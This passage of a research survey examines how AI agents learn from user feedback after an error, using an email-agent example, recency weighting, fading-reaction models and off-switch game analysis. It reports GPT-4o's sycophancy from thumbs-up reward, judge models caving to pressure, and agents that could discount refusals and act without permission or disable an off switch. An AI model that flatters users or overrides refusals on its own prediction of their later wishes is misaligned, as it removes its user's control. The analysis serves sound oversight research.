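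Discounting also outperformed the standard method when preferences changed gradually. In one dataset, opinions on global questions shifted step by step from typical American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting brought accuracy above 60 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the standard method. When preferences didn't change, the two methods performed equally well.

These are good results for a lasting change in preferences, but none of the tests included a shift that later reversed. Each one ended with the new preferences still in force and scored the model against them. The mathematical guarantee has the same limitation because it measures performance against whatever reward produced the newest labels, so a model that perfectly fit an angry user's labels would count as a success.

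The developer of an email agent also lacks the information that Son and colleagues used to set the method's discount, γ. In their theory, they derive γ from a known limit on how much preferences can change in total, and in one set of experiments they calculated it from the actual date of the change.

### Why recency weighting can backfire after an error

The email user approved 21 of 30 requests (70 percent) before the misdirected message and 1 of 10 (10 percent) after it. If every request counts equally, the overall approval rate is 55 percent.

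If each request has 0.9 times the weight of the next one, the weights of the last ten requests add up to (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1 = 6.51, and those of all 40 add up to (1 − 0.9^40) / 0.1 = 9.85. The last ten requests are a quarter of the data but get about 66 percent of the weight. If approvals are spread evenly within each period, the estimate is 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 70, or about 30 percent.

Whether 30 is better than 55 depends on what the user does next. The table continues the example in two ways. In one, the reaction ends after ten requests and the user goes back to approving 70 percent of requests. In the other, the user keeps approving 10 percent.

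| Requests since the error | Reaction fades: equal weights | Reaction fades: discount of 0.9 | Change lasts: equal weights | Change lasts: discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 20 | 58% | 56% | 46% | 17% |
| 30 | 60% | 65% | 40% | 12% |

If the change lasts, discounting is better throughout. If the reaction fades, discounting is much worse at first, with an estimate 40 points below the true long-run rate instead of 15. By the thirtieth request it is ahead, because the bad patch loses its influence on the estimate as quickly as it gained it.

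That recovery needs new feedback. An agent might ask permission only for emails it thinks the user will probably approve, and drop the rest. With the discount, its estimate falls below 50 percent after four requests at the lower rate, so it stops asking and never receives the approvals that would have corrected the estimate. With equal weights, that fall would take 16 requests, but this user's reaction ends after ten, so the agent keeps asking. Similarly, a developer who trains a new version just after the tenth request leaves that version with the estimate at its lowest point.

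DPO can magnify the difference. If each approval counts as a preference for sending over not sending, and the model can match the weighted approval rate exactly, h is 0.2 at 55 percent and −0.83 at 30 percent. Son and colleagues set τ to 0.1 in their language-model tests. At that setting, training with equal weights multiplies the starting model's odds of sending by about 7, while training with discounting divides them by about 4,000. A real model trained on many users' data wouldn't move that far on 40 labels, but they would push it in the same direction in each case.

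Discounting discards data even when nobody has made a mistake. With γ = 0.9 per request, 40 answers carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. A slower discount would give steadier estimates but take longer to reflect a real change, and no single value of γ suits both real and apparent changes. Other methods try to distinguish the two instead of weighting answers by age alone.

### Whether chat feedback is useful for training

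Live feedback is valuable only if it contains information that the developer couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Two recent studies seem to disagree about this.

Liu, Zhang and Choi took messages in which users complained about an answer, for example by asking for a missing label on the axis of a plot. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote a better answer, using either the original request alone or the complaint as well. A reward model compared the results. When given the complaint too, it preferred the answers that used the complaint 48 percent of the time on LMSYS, about the same as chance. When given only the original request, it preferred them 19 percent of the time.

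Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on the rewritten answers. The table gives the models' scores on MT-Bench and WildBench when the training conversations came from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

| Answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
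|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a complaint often reveals something the user had left unsaid. A model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely, and most WildBench instructions are clear. Praise was also a risky signal, because some of it on LMSYS came from people encouraging the model to keep answering harmful requests.

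In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was good and the evaluation was at fault. They also had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint, but checked only whether the revision fixed the problem the user had complained about. The table shows their results for real conversations.

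| Result | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the problem without seeing the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Fixed it after seeing the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Where only the second revision fixed it, a judge model preferred that revision | 34% | 54% |

The last row gives the researchers' explanation for the earlier result. A judge model compares two whole answers, and if it can't spot the error itself, it tends to favor the one with better style. In tests with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly between two revisions 88 percent of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72 percent when it needed the complaint to do so. Even feedback that indicated only that something was wrong helped a little.

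The planted errors provide stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answer. For real conversations, they used an automatic check to determine whether a revision had fixed the problem. Its results agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the check. A revision written with the complaint in view also has an advantage in a test of whether it addresses that complaint.

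The two results are compatible because a complaint can help a model fix one answer and still be poor training material for other requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers without training a model. They also discarded about half of the real complaints as personal, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned wanting it vegan. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter, which probably explains part of the harm.

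Both studies give good reasons to keep feedback on the error itself, but they provide much less evidence about post-error feedback. Every planted error was real, so the complaint was always justified. If an irritated user rejected a correct answer because the previous two were wrong, the model would try to fix a fault that isn't there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treated feedback as equally important wherever it came in a conversation. Their labelled conversations could be used for a first test of whether complaints that follow an earlier failure are less often justified than complaints about a first answer.

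### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which live feedback appears to have made a deployed model worse. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term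 satisfaction more weight.

This supports the fourth link in general, in that feedback given in the moment can train behaviour that serves users badly. But the feedback made the model too agreeable, not too cautious, so this isn't a case of post-error strictness. It is also unknown how much the feedback contributed, because the update changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment.

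OpenAI's testing before the release also failed to stop the problem. The company gave the model to a small number of users, and they liked it, according to measures that included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive numbers. When a test relies on the same reactions as the training, whatever behaviour those reactions reward will score well. If annoyed users had trained an agent to refuse too much, a trial with users who were still annoyed could produce equally good results.

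### Suspicion among AI agents

Language models now supply much of the feedback that other models learn from. Earlier parts of a conversation can change their judgements, even though they don't get tired or angry as people do. In Wu's tests, thirteen models each chose the better of two answers, then were told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91 percent of its choices. An annoyed user's complaints could similarly bias the labels of a judge model that reads them.

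Some models also remain wary after a partner fails. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of games in which each agent solved one part of a password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part, but it died if it submitted a wrong password. Three agents ran the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that set when it failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 made 4.9 checks per game with no memory of earlier games, and 1.3 when it remembered a partner who was always right. When the partner failed in the first game and was reliable in the next ten, Opus averaged 2.1 checks over those ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2.6 checks with no memory to 0.6 with the reliable partner, but averaged 2.8 over the ten reliable games that followed a single failure, slightly more than with no memory. Newer models have since replaced both, and each condition with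 failures had only ten runs.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly singled out the partner that had failed for more checking, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more, including agents that had made no mistake. This broader checking resembles a user's refusal to allow web searches after a misdirected email. But the agents had to infer who had failed, so checking everyone may have been a reasonable response to uncertainty.

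Two failures in a row also had more effect than two far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at the partner after consecutive failures and 24 percent when the same number were spread out. Chen points out that an agent that only counted failures wouldn't make this distinction. The distinction could still be sensible, because consecutive failures suggest a persistent fault more strongly than isolated ones, which look more like bad luck.

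The experiment doesn't show that suspicious models would give harsher training labels, because checking a teammate isn't the same as labelling its work. If they did, developers could clear a judge model's memory before each comparison, which they can't do with people. Chen cleared the models' memory in this way to measure how often each one checked without any history. An agent that supervises another through a long task can't do without its memory, because it needs to know which parts of the work have already gone wrong.

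## Learning methods: ways to separate a passing reaction from a lasting preference

The developer of the email agent must decide how to use the nine refusals before anyone knows whether the user will keep refusing. The agent could learn from them as it does from all other feedback, ignore or discount them, or treat the upset user as an unreliable source. It could also model the reaction and how it fades, or ask the user again later. Each choice assumes something about what the refusals mean.

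### Keeping, dropping or discounting the refusals

Training on all 40 answers equally gives an approval rate of 55 percent. Leaving out the ten requests after the error brings the estimate back to 70 percent, and counting each of them as half an answer gives 61 percent (21.5 approvals out of 35). Recency weighting lowers the estimate by giving the refusals extra influence.

Discarding the feedback a user gives in a set period after each error works if every reaction is temporary and ends by the time the period does. But if the user has come to care more about confidentiality, the agent discards the first clear evidence of that change, and the user has to refuse the same things again after the period ends. The agent should always keep feedback on the error itself.

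The LessWrong post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* uses a small example to show that deleting data can also bias what an agent learns from the rest. The agent chooses between two actions, worth 1/2 and 1/3 on average if we ignore the discount for delayed rewards. The second action sometimes leads to a situation in which a person always interrupts. If the agent deletes every interrupted episode, its data on the second action include only the better outcomes. The action's estimated value rises to 2/3, so the agent starts to prefer it and gets interrupted more often.

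Something similar could happen with email if the agent makes most of its mistakes during audits, when the user sends a lot of confidential mail. Deleting the ten requests after each mistake would then remove much of the evidence about confidential mail, leaving an estimate based mainly on ordinary messages.

### A model of a fading reaction

Instead of choosing a weight in advance, a developer could estimate how strong the reaction is and how quickly it fades. The following model is an illustration, and none of the systems described below uses it:

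logit P(approve) = r(x) − δ · exp(−(t − t_e) / τ)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). It is 0.85 for an approval rate of 70 percent, 0 for 50 percent and −2.2 for 10 percent. The other symbols have these meanings:

- r(x) is the user's usual inclination to approve request x, where x covers features such as the recipient and whether the message is confidential.
- t is the time of the request and t_e the time of the error, in days or in number of requests.
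- δ is how far the error lowers the logit at first.
- τ sets how slowly the reaction fades. After a time τ, 37 percent of it remains.

The second term is zero for requests before the error. It is similar to Koren's day term for film ratings, but it shrinks gradually instead of dropping to zero the next day.

The developer estimates the parameters by finding the values that make the recorded approvals and refusals most probable. For any fixed τ, this is an ordinary logistic regression in which exp(−(t − t_e) / τ) is one more feature of the request and −δ is its weight, so the developer can try several values of τ and keep the one that fits best. Answers from before the error and long after it mostly determine r(x), the size of the drop in approval after the error determines δ, and the speed of recovery determines τ. A single user rarely experiences enough errors to estimate τ well, so it makes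 sense to start from a value typical of many users and adjust it for the individual.

In the model as written, every reaction fades completely. Subtracting a constant c from the logit of every request after the error allows for a lasting change. The table continues the email example for 30 more requests, with τ set to 10 requests. It shows the expected number of approvals in each group of ten if the user eventually returns to approving 70 percent, settles at 50 percent, or stays at 10 percent.

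| Requests after the error | Returns to 70% (c = 0, δ = 5.6) | Settles at 50% (c = 0.85, δ = 4.0) | Stays at 10% (c = 3.04, δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11–20 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 21–30 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 31–40 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The drop was temporary in the first case and partly lasting in the second. After ten requests, the user had given one approval. All the cases predict this, so they can't be told apart at that point.

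Over the next 30 requests, the expected numbers of approvals are about 17, 12 and 3. A user who stays at 10 percent is soon easy to identify. The other two totals differ by only five, and chance typically moves each by between two and three. Even a developer who already knew c, δ and τ for both cases would usually find that the evidence favoured the right one by only about six to one.

The simpler methods give these estimates of the long-run approval rate from the same answers:

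| Method | After 10 requests | After 40, if the user returns to 70% | After 40, if the user settles at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 55% | 56% | 49% |
| Count the first ten at half weight | 61% | 59% | 52% |
| Drop the first ten | 70% | 63% | 55% |

Training on everything comes closest in the last column only because the temporary refusals happen to cancel out the outdated approvals. Dropping ten requests isn't enough in the middle column, since about a third of the reaction remains when the window ends. A window of 30 would give the correct 70 percent there, but it would give 65 percent for the user who has settled at 50 percent. A longer window keeps the result closer to the old estimate, whether or not that estimate is still correct.

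The fading model doesn't have this bias once it includes c. Its estimates would average roughly 70 and 50 percent, but for a single user they would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, even with τ known.

### When the agent stops asking or gets better

If the agent stops asking after the tenth request, it will have no data that could rule out any of the explanations. The regression may still produce values for c and τ, but these will mostly reflect the developer's starting assumptions. If the developer assumed that reactions fade, the agent will eventually start sending mail again with no sign that the user wants it to, and if the developer assumed that they last, the agent will never send mail again.

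As Denrell showed, asking less often doesn't remove the hot stove effect. It also slows learning. An agent that asks about one email in five gets only six answers from the next 30 requests. It should expect about three approvals if the user's reaction is fading completely, and about two if part of it is lasting.

The agent's choice of which emails to ask about causes a different error. Suppose the agent asks only about lunch invitations, and the user approves nearly all of them. Unless r(x) accounts for how harmless these messages are, the model will wrongly estimate that the user has recovered from the agent's mistake.

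When approvals recover because the agent has improved, the recovery can also look like fading anger. Suppose the developer repairs the address book, and the user then sees enough correct addresses to raise their estimate of the agent's accuracy from 77 back to 95 percent. By the earlier calculation, that change alone would return approvals to 70 percent. An agent using the fading model would attribute the whole recovery to time. After the next error, it would expect approvals to return on the same schedule even if nobody had repaired anything.

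A developer can better distinguish fading anger from the effect of a repair by logging every repair and giving it its own term in the model. Releasing the repair to a randomly chosen half of users first works even better. Anger should fade equally in both halves, so any extra recovery among users who have the repair must come from the repair. Low-stakes requests also help, because a user who only doubts the agent's accuracy would still approve most of them, while an angry user would refuse most.

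### Learning which feedback to rely on

A system can also learn from the data how much weight each source of feedback deserves. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this with TriTrust, which learns one reward function R for everybody and a reliability weight α for each person:

P(person k prefers A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k (R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by a weight, α. A positive weight means the person's choices agree with the learned reward, and a weight near zero means the choices carry no information. If the weight is negative, the person consistently chooses the worse option, and the system learns from the reverse of their answers.

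Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust with simulated experts. When one of four experts always favoured the worse option, a robot arm trained with TriTrust succeeded at a sweeping task about 85 percent of the time. An arm trained on the true reward reached 100 percent, and one trained by weighting all experts equally stayed close to zero.

The formula cannot determine the sign of the reward, because reversing the reward and all the weights together predicts the same answers. TriTrust starts everyone with equal weight, so the majority decides the sign. It chose correctly in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed one, and wrongly in all 200 runs with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. If a faulty release upset most users at once, the people reacting to the error could become the majority that decides the sign.

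The experts in the main tests kept the same type throughout, and none became temporarily stricter after a mistake. The closest case was an expert who reversed their answers at random a quarter or half of the time. TriTrust gave that expert a weight near zero or slightly above it, which discounted the good answers along with the reversed ones. Similarly, if a user were strict for one week, their answers from calmer weeks would also count for less. Hosseini and colleagues leave weights that depend on the situation to future work.

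The formula doesn't fit strictness, even if the same user before and after an error is treated as two separate sources. The weight α multiplies the reward gap, while strictness subtracts from it. If the requests after the error were all routine emails that the user normally approves, a user who refused nine in ten would look as if they had reversed their judgement. The system could then learn a negative weight and treat each refusal as evidence in favour of sending. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenting source can override legitimate preferences.

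Separating kinds of feedback may be more useful than separating people. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. One value function learned from when people stepped in, on the assumption that they had judged the robot's behaviour to be getting worse until then. Another learned from how they then moved the robot. The movements were particularly good for working out the person's goal, and the timing was good for predicting corrections. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even for people whose data the system had not trained on.

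For comparison, Wang adapted MILE, an earlier method that separates what a person wants from what they expect the robot to do. In this model, people tend to step in when the value of what they want exceeds the value they expect from the robot by more than some threshold. An error could lead to more interventions by lowering the expected value or the threshold, without changing what the person wants. The corrections train only the part of the model that represents what the person wants.

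The developer of an email agent could similarly compare refusals with edits. If the user refuses far more drafts after an error but edits the accepted ones just as before, the extra refusals probably reflect the user's reaction to the agent more than their taste in emails. Wang didn't compare people's corrections before and after an error, so this use of the method is untested.

### Two systems that learn while people use them

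Some systems update a user's preferences during use, and so face the nine refusals as they arrive. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built one called PAHF, which stores what it learns about each user as short written notes. It handles a request in three steps:

1. It searches the notes for relevant preferences and asks the user a question if the request is still ambiguous.
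2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a personal preference worth keeping and summarises it. The system then merges the summary into the most similar existing note, or adds a new note if none is close enough.

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on simulated users in household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and in online shopping. The agent learned each user's preferences and took a test. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again, and tested it again. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent got right.

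| Version | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the version that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once it had confident notes, it no longer detected ambiguity, so it rarely asked questions, even though the notes were out of date. An email agent that had confidently noted "never send mail" could likewise keep following that note after it was out of date, without asking the user about it.

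These tests don't cover temporary strictness, because the new preferences lasted to the end. Liang and colleagues also prove that, when requests are otherwise clear, an agent that updates after its first mistake following each change makes at most about one mistake per change. A passing reaction would count as two changes, one into strictness and one out of it. The user would signal the first by complaining, but to signal the second they would have to notice that the agent was now too cautious, and they can't correct an email it never proposed. Merging makes this worse because the new note replaces the old text, so the agent may lose its record of what the user wanted before.

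PAHF can store preferences that depend on circumstances, such as wanting tea when sleepy, so it could in principle note that a user wants to check everything for a week after a mistake. An extra round of learning and testing with the original preferences restored would show whether PAHF recovers from a temporary change. A newer benchmark, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), uses dated records of real people's activity, averaging about 400,000 tokens (word fragments) per user. It comes closer by separating lasting preferences from short-term interests, such as those tied to a trip or a purchase. But these interests end with the trip or purchase, which is different from a user calming down after a mistake.

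*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with its user. A logistic regression scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, its riskiness, and how often the user has approved or denied similar actions. In the demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary the user can review later, and those below 0.20 require the user's approval. Every approval or denial adjusts the regression's weights.

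Hedwig asks more often after denials, so unlike an agent that gives up, it keeps collecting evidence when a user becomes strict. Its regression has the same form as the fading model without the fading term, so a developer could add time since the last error as a fourteenth feature. Without it, denials from one bad week keep counting against similar actions until later approvals outweigh them.

The test of Hedwig used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig trained on 20 synthetic decisions from each, replayed three times, and then did two small programming tasks with 11 operations in total. A separate language model judged that the cautious developer would want four check-ins and the permissive one would want none.

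| System | Check-ins for the cautious developer | Check-ins for the permissive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged necessary | 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | 6, including all 4 necessary ones | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2, both necessary | 0 |

Hedwig adapted to the two developers, but only in a single run without real users. Neither developer's strictness changed, so the test did not cover reactions to an error. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight to better track changing preferences, although this would also give more weight to a passing reaction.

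The learned weights are hard to read as preferences. In a separate demonstration, the cautious developer denied changes to a program's public interface, which Hedwig rates as risky. Yet the weight on risky types of change moved 0.24 towards automatic approval for this developer, and 0.33 towards checking in for the permissive one. Other features presumably offset these shifts. Anyone who adds a fading term should therefore check it against what users later do, rather than treat its size as a measure of anger.

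### Changing what people see and what they are asked

Better questions can reduce how much a model has to guess. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour before they judge it and again as training changes the agent. Recordings of this behaviour should be a representative sample, including failures. Hiding failures to get more favourable labels would be manipulative and would make the labels less reliable.

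Their driving experiment didn't test whether a representative sample corrects a reaction to an error. Sample size would matter, because if an email agent gets 95 percent of addresses right, ten randomly chosen emails contain no mistake about 60 percent of the time. A user who saw only those ten might become too confident, so the agent should also show its overall record.

The wording of a question can also help, though the evidence is limited. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, three groups of nine people compared two routes for a delivery vehicle. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards the rewards collected along the route, while asking about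 decision-making had no significant effect.

A second experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh where the vehicle ended up, but it produced a significant shift towards judging the quality of the vehicle's decisions. Training people to judge routes in a particular way had clearer effects than rewording the question. For the more demanding method, however, the training did not carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out. None of these experiments involved a mistake by an agent.

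The most useful change to the email agent would be to separate what the user wants from what they think the agent can do. It could ask, "If this message were certain to reach the right person, would you want it sent?" In the earlier calculation, users who only doubt the agent's accuracy and users who have come to fear leaks would both say yes about 85 percent of the time. Angry users would say yes about 20 percent of the time, if their anger carries over to a hypothetical question. Asking how bad a leak would be could then help to distinguish users who doubt the agent's accuracy from those who fear leaks.

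An agent can also ask how far a refusal extends, with choices that might include "not this message", "not until the address book is fixed" and "never send confidential mail". Hedwig already offers parts of this. Users can have it remember an approval, or withdraw trust from only one area of the code. When a user writes a rule, Hedwig also shows how it has interpreted the rule and asks for confirmation before storing it.

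An upset user may sincerely choose "never" and think differently a week later, so the question works best if the agent asks it again. Two weeks after the error, the agent could show the user the nine refused emails and ask which they would refuse now. A user who is back to approving 70 percent should accept about six of the nine, one who has settled at 50 percent about four, and one who hasn't changed hardly any. Even without a change in preference, one or two of the nine answers would probably change, based on the rates in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. The agent can therefore detect a large recovery from nine answers but can't distinguish a full one from a partial one. The questions also add prompts for users who already click through too many, so an agent should ask them only after a serious error.

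### Obeying a restriction now and learning from it later

An agent can obey a new restriction at once but wait before treating it as a lasting preference. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, provides a formal precedent. It describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in, even though the person interrupted it only to keep it dry.

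Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour that shouldn't affect what it learns about the task. Whether interruptions do affect learning depends on the method. After each action, Q-learning updates its estimate of that action's value using the best action available next, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so forced actions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still learns the best behaviour for the original task, provided the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. They also prove that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

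The proof assumes that the robot already has the correct reward function, but an agent that is still learning preferences does not. A restriction is evidence about what the user wants, so ignoring it forever would be a mistake. The agent can instead delay learning from it.

Suppose the email user writes "never send anything without asking me" an hour after the error. The agent obeys immediately and adds the rule to a list of active restrictions. In its long-term record, it keeps the earlier approvals and marks the rule and the refusals that follow as provisional. It continues to prepare drafts and show their recipients, so the user can see whether it now gets addresses right. After two weeks, it asks whether to keep, narrow or lift the rule, and adds the answer to the long-term record.

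Hedwig implements half of this design. It enforces strict rules separately from its learned policy, so they apply whatever the regression predicts. But it updates the regression immediately after every decision.

An agent could also keep two estimates of a preference that change at different speeds. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) proposes tracking a user with an average over a recent window, which responds quickly, and a second average in which old behaviour loses influence gradually. For the email user, the average over the last ten requests is 10 percent. A slow average that started at 70 percent before those requests and gave each new answer a weight of 2 percent would now be about 59 percent.

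The method then blends the fast and slow averages into one estimate. An equal blend gives about 35 percent, which is wrong whether the reaction fades completely or lasts in full. For feedback that follows an error, it would be better to keep the two averages separate. The fast one can guide what the agent does today, and the slow one can guide what it remembers. A large gap between them is a good reason to ask the user.

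Waiting to update the agent's long-term record can cause harm if the user's preference has really changed. If the user now cares more about confidentiality, an agent that has stored only a restriction on email might still post a confidential file in a group chat. Until the review, it should therefore ask the user before doing anything that carries a similar risk. If the user never answers the review question, the restriction should stay in force, because lifting it automatically would override the user based on a guess about their mood.

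## The risk of discounting: oversight and incentives to manage the user

An agent that can tell a passing reaction from a lasting preference could also use the distinction to overrule its user. If the email agent decides that the nine refusals came from anger that will fade, it may send the next message without permission because it expects the user to approve once calm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when an AI system believes it knows better what they will later prefer. This applies to refusals after an error, because the agent's reason for discounting them is a prediction about what the user will later prefer.

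### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. An agent considering an action can take it immediately, bypassing the person, propose it and wait for the person to allow or block it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The agent's only goal is to get the person what they want, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them.

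Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The difference of 6 is the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

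Now suppose the user becomes strict after an error and blocks a share q of the good actions as well as all the bad ones. Deferring is then worth 7(1 − q). Deferring is still worth 3.5 if the user blocks half of the good actions, but acting becomes better once q exceeds 6/7, or about 86 percent.

An agent that overestimates the user's strictness can therefore lose its reason to defer. If the user blocks half of the good actions but the agent believes the user blocks 90 percent, it values deferring at 0.7 and acts alone. It then gets 1 on average instead of the 3.5 it would get by deferring, and three in ten of its actions do harm that the user would have prevented.

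Treating refusals as pure noise is worse still, because it assumes the user blocks good and bad actions equally often. Deferring would then be worth only (1 − q) × 1, so even occasional refusals would make acting alone the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning striking the robot at random.

### Doubt about the refusals as a reason to ask

The email user's approvals fell from 70 to 10 percent. If 70 percent of the emails are still good and the user approves only good ones, then 0.7(1 − q) = 0.1, so q, the probability that the user refuses a good email, is 6/7. An agent that blamed the whole drop on unfounded strictness would calculate that asking and acting alone have equal value, and one more refusal could make acting alone look better.

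But the refusals may be correct. Perhaps the error revealed a fault that makes nine in ten of the emails harmful.

| Explanation of the refusals | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded: 70% of the emails are good | 1 | 1 |
| Correct: 10% of the emails are good | −17 | 1 |

Asking first is worth 1 whether or not the user's refusals are justified, because the user lets through one good email in ten. Acting without asking is no better if the refusals are unfounded and disastrous if they are justified, so even slight doubt favours asking. With a stricter user who approves only 3.5 percent of requests, acting is better only if the agent is about 97 percent sure that the refusals are unfounded.

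Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ measures how much the chance of permission rises as the action becomes more valuable to the user, and P(correction) is the chance that the user overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty, but it disappears if the user refuses everything, because the refusals then carry no information about value. By this formula, an agent that expects its action to do good has no reason to defer to such a user, even though that user may want control the most.

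The formula alone doesn't settle how an agent should treat an angry user, because it assumes the user's pattern of mistakes is known. The two explanations in the table show why the agent should also be unsure about that pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any belief and any pattern of irrationality, including patterns like post-error strictness that push answers in one direction. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the person isn't fully rational.

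Developers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes an agent less valuable, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that their game has only one source of information about what the person wants. An agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has the agent learn from rewards when to ask, so its reason to defer depends on the rewards being right rather than on doubt about the user.

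### What strict obedience costs

Obeying every order also has a drawback. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

Milli and colleagues model a person who gives an order at each step and a robot that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far. The robot then either obeys or does what it estimates the person would like best. They prove that the best robot of this kind does at least as well as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence. By this argument, an email agent that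 obeyed an angry "never" for years would fail its user.

The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the person, but some inaccuracies are harmless. If the robot chooses the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, misjudging how random the person's mistakes are doesn't change its behaviour. For example, assuming twice as much randomness doubles every estimated preference but leaves their ranking the same. If the robot also relies on prior beliefs about the preferences, the same misjudgement can change its behaviour.

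Leaving out something the person cares about is much more dangerous. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. An email agent that tracks recipients and urgency but not confidentiality could make the same mistake. If the user rejected urgent messages to familiar people because they were confidential, the agent would find no reason for the refusals and attribute them to irritation.

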